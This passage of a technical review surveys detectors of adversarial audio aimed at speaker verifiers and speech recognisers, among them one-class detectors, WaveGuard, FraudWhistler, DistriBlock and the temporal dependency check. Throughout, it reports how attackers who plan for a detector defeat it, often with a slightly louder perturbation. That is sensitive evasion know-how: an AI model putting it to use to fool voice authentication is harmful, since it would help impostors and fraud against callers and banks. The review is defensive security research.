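In another test, the system had to decide whether a single recording contained an unknown attack. The EER was 19% when every recording was adversarial, but 37.3% when the test also included genuine speech. An operator needs the system to work in the second condition, because most callers are genuine. However, the test counted genuine speech and the familiar attacks together as "known", so mistaking a Carlini–Wagner recording for PGD counted as an error, even though an operator would still have blocked it. The 37.3% is therefore not an error rate for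 blocking attacks.

*AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, estimates the perturbation by using a denoising network to estimate the clean speech and subtracting this from the recording. This lowered the EER for unknown attacks from 21.4% to 9.1% when the test contained no genuine speech, but only from 42.9% to 38.0% when genuine speech was included. In the latter case, the EER was still 39.4% when the researchers supplied the exact perturbation, so a better denoiser would probably not have helped much.

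In their 2024 paper, Joshi and colleagues asked the question that matters most to an operator: is this recording genuine or adversarial? They trained a detector on four attacks against four speaker recognisers, and then trained four more detectors, each with one attack left out. The full detector had an EER of 8.9% and an AUC of 0.961 across all four attacks. The others had these results on genuine speech and the missing attack:

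| Attack left out of training | EER on that attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 14.7% | 0.916 |
| PGD, limit on total energy | 9.5% | 0.956 |
| PGD, limit on each sample | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 4.5% | 0.983 |

These figures are far better than Li and colleagues' worst result of 50.55%, probably because the training set included attacks similar to each one left out. FGSM is essentially PGD with a single step, so the two versions of PGD in the training set were close to it. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no such close match, and the detector did worst on it. Li and colleagues' two methods had even less in common, since one changes every value of the input and the other changes a few. The paper doesn't give the full detector's EER for each attack, so it is unclear how much of the 14.7% comes from leaving the attack out of training and how much from the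 attack being hard to detect anyway.

Broad training on speaker attacks helped much less when the target was a speech recogniser. When Villalba and colleagues ran their network on such attacks, it identified the attack correctly in only 5% of cases and labelled about half of the adversarial files as genuine. Training a new final stage on 100 recordings from this setting raised overall accuracy to 50%, but the system then labelled 69% of genuine recordings as attacks. A network they had trained to estimate the loudness of the perturbation did better, recognising 82% of genuine speech. Perhaps the loudness of a perturbation depends less on the target than its finer pattern does.

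The genuine speech had changed here too, from YouTube clips of celebrities to audiobooks, so some of the errors may have been unrelated to the attacks.

### Training on genuine speech alone

A one-class detector trains on no attacks at all, so it can't overfit to them. It learns what genuine speech looks like and flags whatever lies far from it. The version that Wang and colleagues use comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, who developed it for images. A neural network turns each genuine training recording i into a point zᵢ, and training looks for a small sphere, with centre c and radius R, that encloses most of these points. Wang and colleagues write the objective as:

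minimise R² + (1/n) × Σ over i of max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

Here n is the number of recordings. The first term favours a small sphere, and the second adds a penalty for every point outside it. For a new recording x, which the network maps to the point z(x), the detector calculates the distance to the centre:

d(x) = ‖z(x) − c‖

It flags x as adversarial if d(x) > R and otherwise accepts it as genuine.

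Ruff and colleagues divide the penalties by νn instead of n, where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. They prove that ν is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the sphere. A small example illustrates why this matters. Suppose that the network reduces each recording to two numbers, that the centre is (3, 2), and that five genuine recordings land at (4, 2), (2, 3), (3, 0), (5, 1) and (6, 6). Their squared distances from the centre are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 25. With ν = 0.3, νn is 1.5, and three possible spheres score as follows:

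- R² = 4: 4 + (1 + 21)/1.5 = 18.7
- R² = 5: 5 + 20/1.5 = 18.3
- R² = 25: 25 + 0 = 25

The best choice is R² = 5, or R ≈ 2.24. It leaves out only the unusual recording at (6, 6), because enlarging the sphere to include that one would cost more than the penalty. The detector then treats four new recordings like this:

| New recording | Position | d(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, quiet room | (4, 3) | 1.41 | Accept |
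| Genuine, noisy street | (5, 4) | 2.83 | Flag (false rejection) |
| Adversarial, strong perturbation | (7, 5) | 5.00 | Flag |
| Adversarial, faint perturbation | (3, 4) | 2.00 | Accept (miss) |

Both errors are typical of the method because the detector measures how unusual a recording is, and a recording made on a noisy street can be more unusual than one with a faint adversarial perturbation.

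Without ν, the objective in this example is 7.4 for every R² between 0 and 1 and rises after that, so the best sphere has none of the five recordings in its interior. Wang and colleagues' formula as written therefore can't give a usable radius. In practice, they took the threshold from validation recordings.

In the example the points stay where they are, but in real training the network also learns where to put them. A network that maps every recording to the centre gets a perfect score with R = 0 but detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and avoid it by fixing the centre before training, usually at the average of the untrained network's outputs, and by leaving out the constant terms that would let the network give the same output for every input. Wang and colleagues' formula includes the centre among the values to optimise. Their detector did not collapse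 entirely, but plain one-class training packed the training speech so tightly that other genuine speech fell outside the sphere.

### AdvSV 2.0 and CODA-OCC

AdvSV 2.0, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, is by far the largest test of a one-class detector for adversarial audio. It contains roughly 630,000 adversarial recordings, about 800 hours in total. The researchers used audiobook recordings from 5,669 speakers in the Libri-Light collection to attack four speaker verifiers, individually and in groups of three. They kept the resulting files and also played them in the soundproof studio through three loudspeakers (about $50 to $300 each), recording the playback on three phones (about $310 to $900 each).

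Some attacks used a neural replay simulator, a network that predicts how a recording will sound after playback. The simulator doubled the success rate against RawNet. When attackers had no access to the target, it raised the success rate against the ECAPA verifier from 57.8% to 75.8%.

The one-class detectors take their input from the pre-trained speech model wav2vec 2.0. Wang and colleagues trained them on genuine speech from 500 Libri-Light speakers. They tested the detectors on other Libri-Light speakers and on VoxCeleb2, which comes from YouTube and includes background noise and overlapping voices. The baseline is the existing detector that cleans the audio with a vocoder (software that synthesises speech from a compact description) and compares the verifier's scores before and after.

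| Detector | EER | Libri-Light speech flagged | VoxCeleb2 speech flagged | Miss rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder baseline | 19.8% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% | 0.90 |
| Plain one-class | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 0.67 |
| One-class with contrastive training | 18.1% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% | 0.88 |
| One-class with domain alignment | 13.5% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% | 0.93 |
| CODA-OCC (both additions) | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% | 0.95 |

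Plain one-class training avoided overfitting to known attacks, but it overfitted to audiobooks and so flagged two thirds of the genuine YouTube speech. The two additions address this in different ways.

The layers of wav2vec 2.0 hold different information. Early layers mostly represent the sound itself, and later ones represent speech sounds and then word meanings. Fitting them all into one sphere discards much of this information, so contrastive training gives each layer its own sphere. It keeps each layer's points close to their own centre and to a shared centre for genuine speech, and pushes the centres of different layers apart. This halved the EER without any VoxCeleb2 recordings in training.

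Domain alignment does use VoxCeleb2. It fits one sphere to each collection and adds two terms to the objective, the squared distance between the two centres and the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distributions of two sets of features differ. These terms train the network to ignore whatever distinguishes an audiobook from a YouTube clip. Adding VoxCeleb2 to the plain detector's training data gave an EER of 30.7%, against 13.5% with alignment, so most of the gain comes from the alignment and not from the extra speech. Each term also helped by itself, with an EER of 18.9% when only the centres were aligned and 16.7% when only the features were aligned.

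CODA-OCC's network had trained on 459 other speakers from VoxCeleb2, so its 19.9% on that collection is a result on new speakers but not on an unseen kind of speech. The 33.2% of the version with contrastive training alone is the best guide to how a one-class detector handles a new collection. CODA-OCC's overall EER also combines very different results on the two collections, which contribute almost equal numbers of recordings to the test. An operator would turn away about one genuine recording in 38 or one in five, depending on which collection its callers resemble.

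### Perturbation or playback?

The miss rate of 11.2% looks like good evidence that CODA-OCC recognises perturbations it has never met. But an earlier collection from the same group, *AdvSV* (2023), suggests another explanation. It tested a simpler one-class detector under several conditions. The ranges cover two versions of the attack:

| Genuine speech used in training | Recordings to detect | EER |
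|---|---|---|
| Original | Replayed speech with no perturbation | 6.7% |
| Original | Replayed adversarial audio | 3.2–3.5% |
| Original | Adversarial files, not replayed | 66.7–69.8% |
| Replayed | Replayed adversarial audio | 33.5–34.6% |

The detector had learned to recognise playback but very little about perturbations. It easily found replayed recordings, whether or not they contained a perturbation. On digital attacks it did worse than guessing, because it tended to rate adversarial files as more normal than genuine speech. When the normal speech it was trained on included replayed speech, it lost most of its ability to find replayed attacks.

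CODA-OCC could be doing much the same. Only 45,352 of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 are digital attacks, so they make up at most 8.3% of the 547,264 adversarial recordings in the test set. A detector could miss every digital attack and still achieve a miss rate of 11.2%. Wang and colleagues don't report results for digital attacks separately, so we can't tell whether CODA-OCC detects them. It uses much richer features than the 2023 detector and may well detect some perturbations directly.

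If the detector does rely on playback, it could still be useful against attackers who need a loudspeaker. However, every replayed attack in the test but none of the genuine speech passed through the studio's phones. The detector may therefore have partly learned to flag the sound of a phone microphone, which would also be present in a real customer's call.

The attacks were also all forms of PGD, so they were less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues leave other types to future work. The experiment has no two-class detector for comparison, so it doesn't test their argument that one-class training generalises better. Joshi and colleagues measured EERs of 4.5 to 14.7% for attacks left out of training, a range that includes CODA-OCC's 11.2%, but they used digital attacks and different speech.

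The development of CODA-OCC also involved some adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest EER on validation recordings, and calculating an EER requires adversarial audio as well as genuine speech. They list only genuine speech as validation data, but the collection has about 82,000 adversarial recordings outside the test set. If they used those for validation, they chose both the network and its threshold using the same kinds of attack that they then tested.

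No attacker in the experiment tried to evade CODA-OCC. The replay simulator helps a perturbation survive playback through a loudspeaker, but it isn't designed to keep d(x) below the threshold.

A detection threshold may also no longer fit when an operator meets a new attack or a new kind of caller. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to clean every recording instead of detecting the adversarial ones. Its network adds a learned noise that disrupts the adversarial perturbation. Under one strong white-box attack, cleaning reduced the EER of an ECAPA verifier from 69% to 4.5%. The EER was 1.3% with neither attack nor cleaning. Cleaning needs no detection threshold, but it doesn't alert the operator to an attack.

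## Can the recogniser's own behaviour reveal an attack?

An operator can also detect an attack by cleaning a recording and comparing the recogniser's output before and after. An attacker tunes a perturbation in many small steps for one recording and one recogniser, so a mild change to the sound, or a switch to a second recogniser, should alter an adversarial output more than a genuine one. The comparison works well against attackers who ignore the detector, often with AUCs above 0.95. Attackers who plan for it have beaten most versions tested against them, though often only with a much louder perturbation.

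### The general rule

Most of these detectors flag a recording x if

D( f(x), f(T(x)) ) > θ

Here f is the recogniser, T is a mild change to the sound, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a speaker verifier, D is the difference between two similarity scores. For a speech recogniser, it is usually the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the transcript's length.

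The rule works only if the recogniser's output on genuine audio is stable, and it mostly is. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) added random noise of up to 0.1% of full scale to audiobook speech. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, got about 5% of words wrong with or without the noise. An adversarial perturbation within the same limit raised this to 38%.

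*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of how an adversarial transcript changes when the audio is altered. In the first, an attack made a recogniser transcribe "this is no place for you" as "hey google". When the researchers lowered the recording's sampling rate and then restored it, the recogniser transcribed the original sentence. The two transcripts are 19 edits apart and the longer one has 24 characters, so the character error rate is 19/24 = 0.79. In the second, a more robust attack produced "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After the researchers rounded the samples more coarsely, the transcript became "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The character error rate is only 6/43 = 0.14, and a threshold low enough to catch this attack might well flag some genuine speech too.

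### WaveGuard's five transformations

WaveGuard, a detector for speech recognisers, applies this rule with one of five transformations. Hussain and colleagues tested it on 100 Common Voice clips and their adversarial versions. The table gives AUCs for three of their four attacks. The playback attack accounts for the effects of a room, though it succeeded in only 47% of attempts. The universal attack uses a single perturbation to spoil the transcript of any recording.

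| Transformation | Effect on the sound | Carlini–Wagner | Playback attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Keeps 6,000 samples per second and fills in the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Quantisation | Rounds every sample to one of 64 levels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Filtering | Weakens the lowest and highest frequencies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel re-synthesis | Rebuilds the sound from the energy in 80 frequency bands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
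| LPC re-synthesis | Rebuilds the sound from a simple model of the vocal tract | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The choice of transformation hardly matters here. The researchers set the strength of most transformations by their AUC on the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the scores in that column are slightly inflated. The universal attack is harder to detect because it garbles the original sentence instead of replacing it, so the two transcripts have more in common.

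WaveGuard needs no training and works with any recogniser, but it has to transcribe each clip twice. On the researchers' processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per transcription. The transformations added between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds, so the delay is modest if both transcriptions run in parallel.

### When the attacker plans for the transformation

Hussain and colleagues then attacked WaveGuard with full knowledge of it, looking for a perturbation that gives the target phrase both with and without the transformation. They started with a limit of 500 on the change to any sample, where full scale is 32,768, and raised it for the transformations that held out. Loudness is again relative to the speech:

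| Transformation | Loudness of perturbation | Exact target, untransformed | Exact target, transformed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC re-synthesis | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel re-synthesis | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
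| LPC re-synthesis | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel re-synthesis | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC re-synthesis | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel re-synthesis | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

An attacker can defeat filtering by making the perturbation about one decibel louder. The AUC of 0.11 for quantisation means that the adversarial transcripts had become much more stable than the genuine ones, so the detector would flag the wrong recordings. The two kinds of re-synthesis kept detecting attacks until the peak of the perturbation was about 15 to 18% of the peak of the speech, which anyone listening would notice.

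The high AUCs at −29.4 decibels partly measure how well the detector catches attacks that had already failed, since most of those recordings did not produce the exact target even without the transformation. But with mel re-synthesis in place, the untransformed transcripts differed from the target in only about 11% of characters on average, and a voice assistant might still act on some of them.

### Why re-synthesis held up better

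Filtering and quantisation preserve most of the waveform. A quantised recording still has 16,000 samples per second, each with 64 possible values, which leaves plenty of room for a perturbation.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps far less of the original audio. It models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20, and the weights reflect the shape of the vocal tract at that moment. WaveGuard calculates 20 new weights every 12.5 milliseconds, or 1,600 per second, and then rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through the resulting filter. This discards whatever the weights don't capture, so a perturbation can survive only by changing the weights, which carry the speech sounds that people hear.

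Mel re-synthesis works in a similar way. It keeps the energy in each band but discards the phase, which is the exact timing of the waves within each frequency, and then has to estimate it. Hussain and colleagues found that this rebuilding step distorts the sound enough to change the features that the recogniser computes from it, so the perturbation does not come through intact even though DeepSpeech also uses mel features.

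*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind AdvSV 2.0) reports a feasibility test for speaker verification that supports the same conclusion. The test measured how much further a distortion lowers the verifier's score for adversarial audio than for genuine speech, first with an attacker unaware of the distortion and then with one who plans for it. This gap fell from 0.18 to −0.16 for filtering and from 0.61 to 0.24 for quantisation, but rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for mel re-synthesis and barely changed for LPC (0.17 to 0.16). It stayed large for white noise (0.68 to 0.59), probably because the attacker can't know in advance which noise the detector will draw.

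### Neural codecs and weak attacks

Some of this resistance may be due to a weak attack. Some transformations make it hard to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. For filtering and quantisation, Hussain and colleagues could calculate this response as if the transformation did nothing. That shortcut failed for both kinds of re-synthesis, so they had to write versions of both that allow a proper calculation.

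Prescott and colleagues show how much this can matter in a study of neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into entries from learned codebooks. The first codebook describes the sound roughly, and each later one describes what the earlier ones left out. The researchers passed every recording through a codec before transcribing it. This defence cleans the audio without trying to detect attacks, but it uses the same kind of transformation.

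The codec defence worked well against attackers who ignored it. When the attack made Whisper get 38% of words wrong, three codecs reduced the error rate to 9–11%, while the older formats MP3 and Opus reduced it only to about 19%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few damage the speech and too many preserve the perturbation.

The researchers then tried two attacks that take the codec into account. The first used the same shortcut of treating the codec as if it did nothing. Whisper's error rate behind the codecs was only about 7%, even with a perturbation limit five times as large, but this is poor evidence of protection because the attack had hardly made progress towards its goal. The shortcut ignores the discrete step of choosing the nearest codebook entry. The second attack replaced that step with a smooth approximation, which caused far more errors and removed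 most of the advantage of using an intermediate number of codebooks.

Both attacks were untargeted, and nobody compared transcripts before and after the codec, so these results don't give a miss rate for a codec-based detector. They do, however, affect how to read WaveGuard's adaptive results. The −15 decibels for mel re-synthesis is the loudness one attack needed, and a better attack might need less. But Hussain and colleagues avoided the crudest shortcut for their strongest defences, so the gap is probably smaller than it was for codecs.

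### Adding noise to the sound

*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) describes an early version of the idea, a detector that adds random noise in growing steps until the recognised word changes. The noise level at that point is the flooding score, and a low score suggests an attack. The detector computes five scores, one with noise at all frequencies and one for each quarter of the frequency range, and combines them with a set of decision trees.

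The researchers report that the detector caught 93.5% of adversarial clips (its recall), missing 6.5%, and that 91.8% of the clips it flagged were adversarial (its precision). The test had 856 adversarial and 900 genuine clips, so the detector caught about 800 attacks and also flagged about 71 genuine clips, a false rejection rate of roughly 8%. That rate would be high for a telephone menu, the paper's intended use.

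Noise at 6 to 8 kilohertz gave the weakest single score, although MEH-FEST found the FakeBob perturbation in almost the same range. These results are consistent because MEH-FEST measures energy already in the audio, while flooding depends on disturbing the recogniser, and speech recognisers rely mostly on lower frequencies.

These results cover only one attack on a ten-word recogniser, and the researchers say they don't establish security against more complex attacks. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023) later tested noise flooding on seven full speech recognisers. Its average AUC was 0.90 against the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 0.59 against the genetic attack, which it was built to detect. The genetic attack changes only some of the words in a whole sentence, so flooding seems to have little to detect.

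### Adding noise to the letter scores

Flooding may run the recogniser many times for one clip. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) avoids this by adding noise after the network has run. Its detector runs the network once to get the logits, the raw scores for each letter in each frame. It adds random noise to these scores four times, decodes each noisy copy into text, and flags the recording if these transcripts differ too much, on average, from the original transcript.

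This works because the gap between the scores of the best and second-best letters tends to be smaller in adversarial audio. In a sample of 50 genuine and 50 adversarial recordings, the gap clustered around 4 to 6 for adversarial audio, while for genuine speech it was often larger, up to about 10. Suppose the gap is 5 in an adversarial frame and 10 in a genuine one, and that the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 3, the value the researchers chose. The difference between two noisy scores then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2. The second-best letter overtakes the best about 12% of the time in the adversarial frame and about 1% of the time in the genuine one. Over a few dozen frames, this garbles the adversarial transcript but leaves the genuine one mostly intact.

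On DeepSpeech, the detector made no errors on 500 Carlini–Wagner recordings, 500 recordings from a black-box attack, and their genuine counterparts. Park and colleagues also played 500 adversarial recordings and the 500 genuine ones through a loudspeaker half a metre from a phone. In this test, the detector missed 1.4% of the attacks and flagged 0.6% of the genuine speech.

An existing detector that filters the sound missed 98.6% of the same replayed attacks. WaveGuard's filter caught every playback attack in its test, but the attack that Park and colleagues used already includes a band-pass filter in its design, because loudspeakers and microphones remove some frequencies. An attack can thus defeat a detector by accident if it is designed to survive the same distortions that the detector applies.

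The evidence on logit noising is limited in two ways. Park and colleagues tuned the noise level and threshold on two of the attacks they later tested. On a playback attack not used for tuning, the detector missed 1 of 16 recordings, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. They also left adaptive attacks for future work. They expect that an attacker would need a lot of computation to widen the gap between letters' scores, but making an attack slow to prepare is weak protection.

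### Comparing several recognisers

A detector can also vary the recogniser instead of the sound. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes MVP-Ears, which sends each recording to several speech recognisers at once. It converts the transcripts into phonetic codes, so that "there" and "their" count as the same word. It then scores the similarity between the target recogniser's transcript and each of the others from 0 to 1, and a classifier uses these scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial. MVP-Ears was 99.88% accurate.

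Detection here depends on adversarial audio not transferring between recognisers, and in 2019 it barely transferred. Zeng and colleagues changed one setting in Kaldi, the recogniser that CommanderSong targets, and the CommanderSong recordings stopped working. They also failed to make a recording that fooled two consecutive versions of DeepSpeech.

They prepared for better attacks anyway. Their classifier receives only similarity scores, so they could invent scores for attacks that did not exist yet and train it on those. With three extra recognisers, for example, scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35 would represent an attack that also fools the first of them. A classifier trained this way should still detect an attack as long as at least one recogniser resists it.

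Transfer has since improved. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared recordings using only a small version of Whisper. The recordings raised the word error rate of other recognisers by 26.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method did. This threatens MVP-Ears less than it may seem, because recognisers that make different mistakes still disagree, and an attacker goes unnoticed only if they all make the same mistake.

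The result may matter more for re-synthesis, because Liao and colleagues perturb learned features of speech and then use a vocoder to turn the features into sound. A perturbation that has already come out of a vocoder could plausibly survive re-synthesis. However, their figures cover recognisers hardened by training, not detectors like WaveGuard.

### Re-synthesis for speaker verifiers

The vocoder check that served as the baseline for AdvSV 2.0 comes from Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*. With V(x) for the re-synthesised recording, the suspicion score is

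s(x) = | f(xₑ, x) − f(xₑ, V(x)) |

In an invented example, an impostor's recording scores 0.70 and its copy scores 0.35, so the difference, s(x), is 0.35. For a genuine customer whose recording scores 0.72 and whose copy scores 0.69, s(x) is 0.03. Wu and colleagues found that a neural vocoder worked better than Griffin–Lim, a classical algorithm for rebuilding sound from a spectrogram, and that the vocoder doesn't have to match the speech collection it will be used on.

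Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) replaced the vocoder with neural codecs in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*. The best of the 15 they compared, the Descript codec, had a higher detection rate than seven earlier detectors. That codec is also one of the three in Prescott and colleagues' experiments, so an attacker can plan for it, at least when the target is a speech recogniser and any wrong transcript will do.

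However, the vocoder check missed 30% of attacks in the AdvSV 2.0 test, where some recordings targeted a different verifier. Playback may also have helped the attacks evade the check, because a perturbation that survives a loudspeaker and a microphone may survive a vocoder too.

### Training on the verifier's instability

FraudWhistler uses a classifier to combine the effects of several distortions. It makes eight altered copies of a recording with added noise, echo, coarser rounding, compression, short gaps and missing frequencies, using two strengths each for the noise and the rounding. It leaves out both kinds of re-synthesis because they were too slow. The features are the change in the verifier's score for each copy; the variance, range, mean and maximum of these changes; and the differences between the two strengths. The classifier is a one-class support vector machine, which draws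 a boundary around the features of genuine speech in its training data.

Wang and colleagues trained it on 700 genuine recordings from ten speakers, and tested it on 300 more and on 500 adversarial recordings from five attacks. They did this for verification and for two kinds of identification, in which the system picks a speaker from a list and may or may not answer "none of these":

| Task | Adversarial audio detected | Genuine speech turned away | Adversarial audio stopped, with detector | Adversarial audio stopped, without detector |
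|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 87.8% | 5.7% | 97.6% | 16.6% |
| Identification, always names a speaker | 86.2% | 5.7% | 100% | 23.4% |
| Identification, may answer "none" | 94.0% | 7.3% | 98.4% | 17.2% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% is the average of the fourth column, where an attack counts as stopped if the detector flags it or if it fails to fool the recogniser. The detection rate is lower, at 86 to 94%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the question is how many attacks succeed or how well the detector recognises adversarial audio. In verification, 83.4% of the adversarial recordings would have fooled the system without the detector and 2.4% still did with it, so the detector missed only about 3% of the attacks that would have succeeded. But 98.7%, read as a detection rate, overstates how well the detector recognises adversarial audio.

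WaveGuard detected 69 to 86% of the same recordings. It did worst on universal perturbations and on those the attacker had hidden beneath louder sounds.

FraudWhistler probably adds more running time than reported. Wang and colleagues give an overhead of 3.4 milliseconds, about 2% of the verifier's own running time. That figure includes making the copies and deciding, but apparently not the eight extra runs of the verifier.

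The adaptive attack searched for perturbations that keep the score steady under all six distortions. It succeeded about 75% of the time once the speech was less than 15 decibels above the perturbation. The paper still reports a worst-case accuracy of 84% because it also takes human listeners into account. As the perturbation grows, the detector gets worse and people get better at noticing it, and the two are equally accurate at 84%.

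This figure is only useful when someone is listening. A bank's automated telephone line has no listener, so an attacker can make the perturbation louder, up to the point where the verifier rejects the audio. The listening test may also overstate how well people detect attacks, because the 31 volunteers seem to have heard only adversarial clips, and anyone who answered "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%.

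### Reading the recogniser's uncertainty

DistriBlock changes neither the sound nor the recogniser. It reads the probabilities that a speech recogniser gives to each possible symbol at each time step, on the theory that an attack leaves the recogniser less certain. One measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ over i of [ pᵢ × log pᵢ ]

If a recogniser with four symbols gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the median probability is 0.01. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy rises to 1.11 and the median to 0.20. DistriBlock computes the entropy, median, minimum and maximum at each step, along with two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. It summarises each of these six measures over the recording in four ways, which gives 24 scores.

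The simplest version fits a bell curve to the values of one score for genuine speech and flags recordings that are improbable under that curve. Another version feeds all the scores to a small neural network. Pizarro and colleagues tested both on seven recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 clips of up to five seconds for each. The median probability, averaged over time, consistently worked best, which surprised them. Entropy did about as well and has a clearer rationale.

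With that single score, the average AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.99 for clean speech and 0.97 for speech with background noise. At a threshold meant to reject no more than 1% of genuine speech, the average accuracy was 91.6%. Half of the recordings were adversarial, so the check must have missed about 16% of the attacks, despite the high AUC. It adds only about 20 milliseconds, because the recogniser has already computed the probabilities.

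The detector did worse on untargeted attacks, with average AUCs of 0.87 for projected gradient descent and 0.60 for the genetic attack. When set to catch at least half of the untargeted attacks, it flagged 49% of genuine speech on average.

An adaptive attacker can steer the score towards its usual value for genuine speech. When Pizarro and colleagues did this, the detector's accuracy fell to about 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The attack needed louder noise, only 5 to 18 decibels below the speech, compared with 31 to 54 decibels for ordinary Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The researchers therefore added a second check, which removes noise from the recording and compares the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This brought average accuracy back up to between 88 and 97%, depending on the version of the detector.

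But the attacker in that experiment planned only for DistriBlock and not for the second check, so the 97% figure doesn't show how well the pair would work against an attacker who knew about both. Nobody tested that. WaveGuard's results suggest that filtering makes an attack only slightly harder once the attacker knows about it. However, noise removal may be harder to plan for than WaveGuard's simple filter, and an attacker who has to get past both checks at once has less freedom.

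### Attacks that change only a few words

Comparing transcripts can miss an attack that changes very few characters, however good the transformation is. For example, a perturbation might make the recogniser transcribe "do not pay the invoice" as "do now pay the invoice". Even if the transformation restores the original sentence perfectly, the two transcripts differ by only one character in 22, a character error rate of 0.05. Transcripts of genuine speech often change that much when the audio is transformed, so such a small difference is weak evidence of an attack. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in MVP-Ears, where an attack can succeed if the spoken sentence is already very similar to the malicious command. This restricts the attacker a lot, but may not stop one who can choose the spoken sentence or wait for a suitable one.

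Detectors that don't use transcripts can avoid this problem. One option is to attack the incoming recording and measure how much the noise energy changes. A first attack usually changes it more than a second, so a small change suggests that the recording already contains a perturbation. This test doesn't depend on how many words the attacker changed or how well the recogniser transcribes the recording. But it could be slow. Pizarro and colleagues kept their clips short because attacking a longer one can take up to an hour, and an operator would need a much faster method to test every call.

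## Does the temporal dependency check work?

The temporal dependency check, proposed by Yang and colleagues in 2018, cuts off the end of a recording and has the recogniser transcribe both the shortened version and the whole one. It flags the recording if the two transcripts begin differently. The check still does fairly well against attackers who want a particular transcript and don't plan for the check. Attackers who do plan for it have beaten it every time, with a perturbation only about one decibel louder.

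### How the check works

A recogniser usually transcribes the start of a spoken sentence much the same way with or without the rest. The false transcription of an adversarial recording may be less stable, because the attacker tuned the perturbation on the whole recording. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in most of the original tests, processes a recording in both directions, so any letter can depend on sound that comes later. If the false words at the start depend on that later sound, removing it should change them.

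The detector takes the first part of the audio, a fraction k of its length, and gets a transcript of it. It also gets a transcript of the whole recording and keeps only as much of the beginning as it needs to match the length of the first transcript. The suspicion score is

s(x) = (edits needed to turn one beginning into the other) / (number of words compared)

Yang and colleagues give these transcripts for k = 1/2:

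| | Genuine speech | Adversarial audio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | then good bye said the rats and they went home | this is an adversarial example |
| First half | then good bye said the raps | thes on adequate |
| Whole transcript, cut to the same length | then good bye said the rats | this is an |
| Word error | 1/6 = 0.17 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The score can also count characters instead of words. The code that Yang and colleagues released removes the spaces first. The genuine sentence then needs one edit in 22 characters, an error of 0.05, and the adversarial one needs 10 edits in 14 characters, an error of 0.71. A third measure counts the words that match before the first difference and divides by the length of the longer transcript. This gives 5/10 for the genuine sentence and 0/5 for the adversarial one. Unlike with the error scores, a low value is suspicious.

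The genuine sentence doesn't get a perfect score, because the recogniser transcribed "rats" as "raps" without the words that followed it. An operator therefore has to set the threshold high enough to tolerate some disagreement.

The temporal dependency check needs no training, adversarial examples or access to the recogniser's internal values, so an operator can use it with a commercial service that returns only text. With k = 1/2, it adds about half the computation of a full transcription for each recording.

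### The original tests

Yang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 50 recordings from each of two speech collections. With a cut at one half, the check had these AUCs:

| Measure | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Word error | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Character error | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Matching words at the start | 0.859 | 0.806 |

All of these results are better than the baseline, a trained LSTM. Moving the cut made little difference on LibriSpeech, where the AUC for word error stayed between 0.930 and 0.955. Character error with a cut at four fifths gave the highest AUC, 0.969. With 50 recordings of each kind, an AUC of 0.93 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so chance could explain most of these differences. The paper gives no false rejection rate at a fixed threshold.

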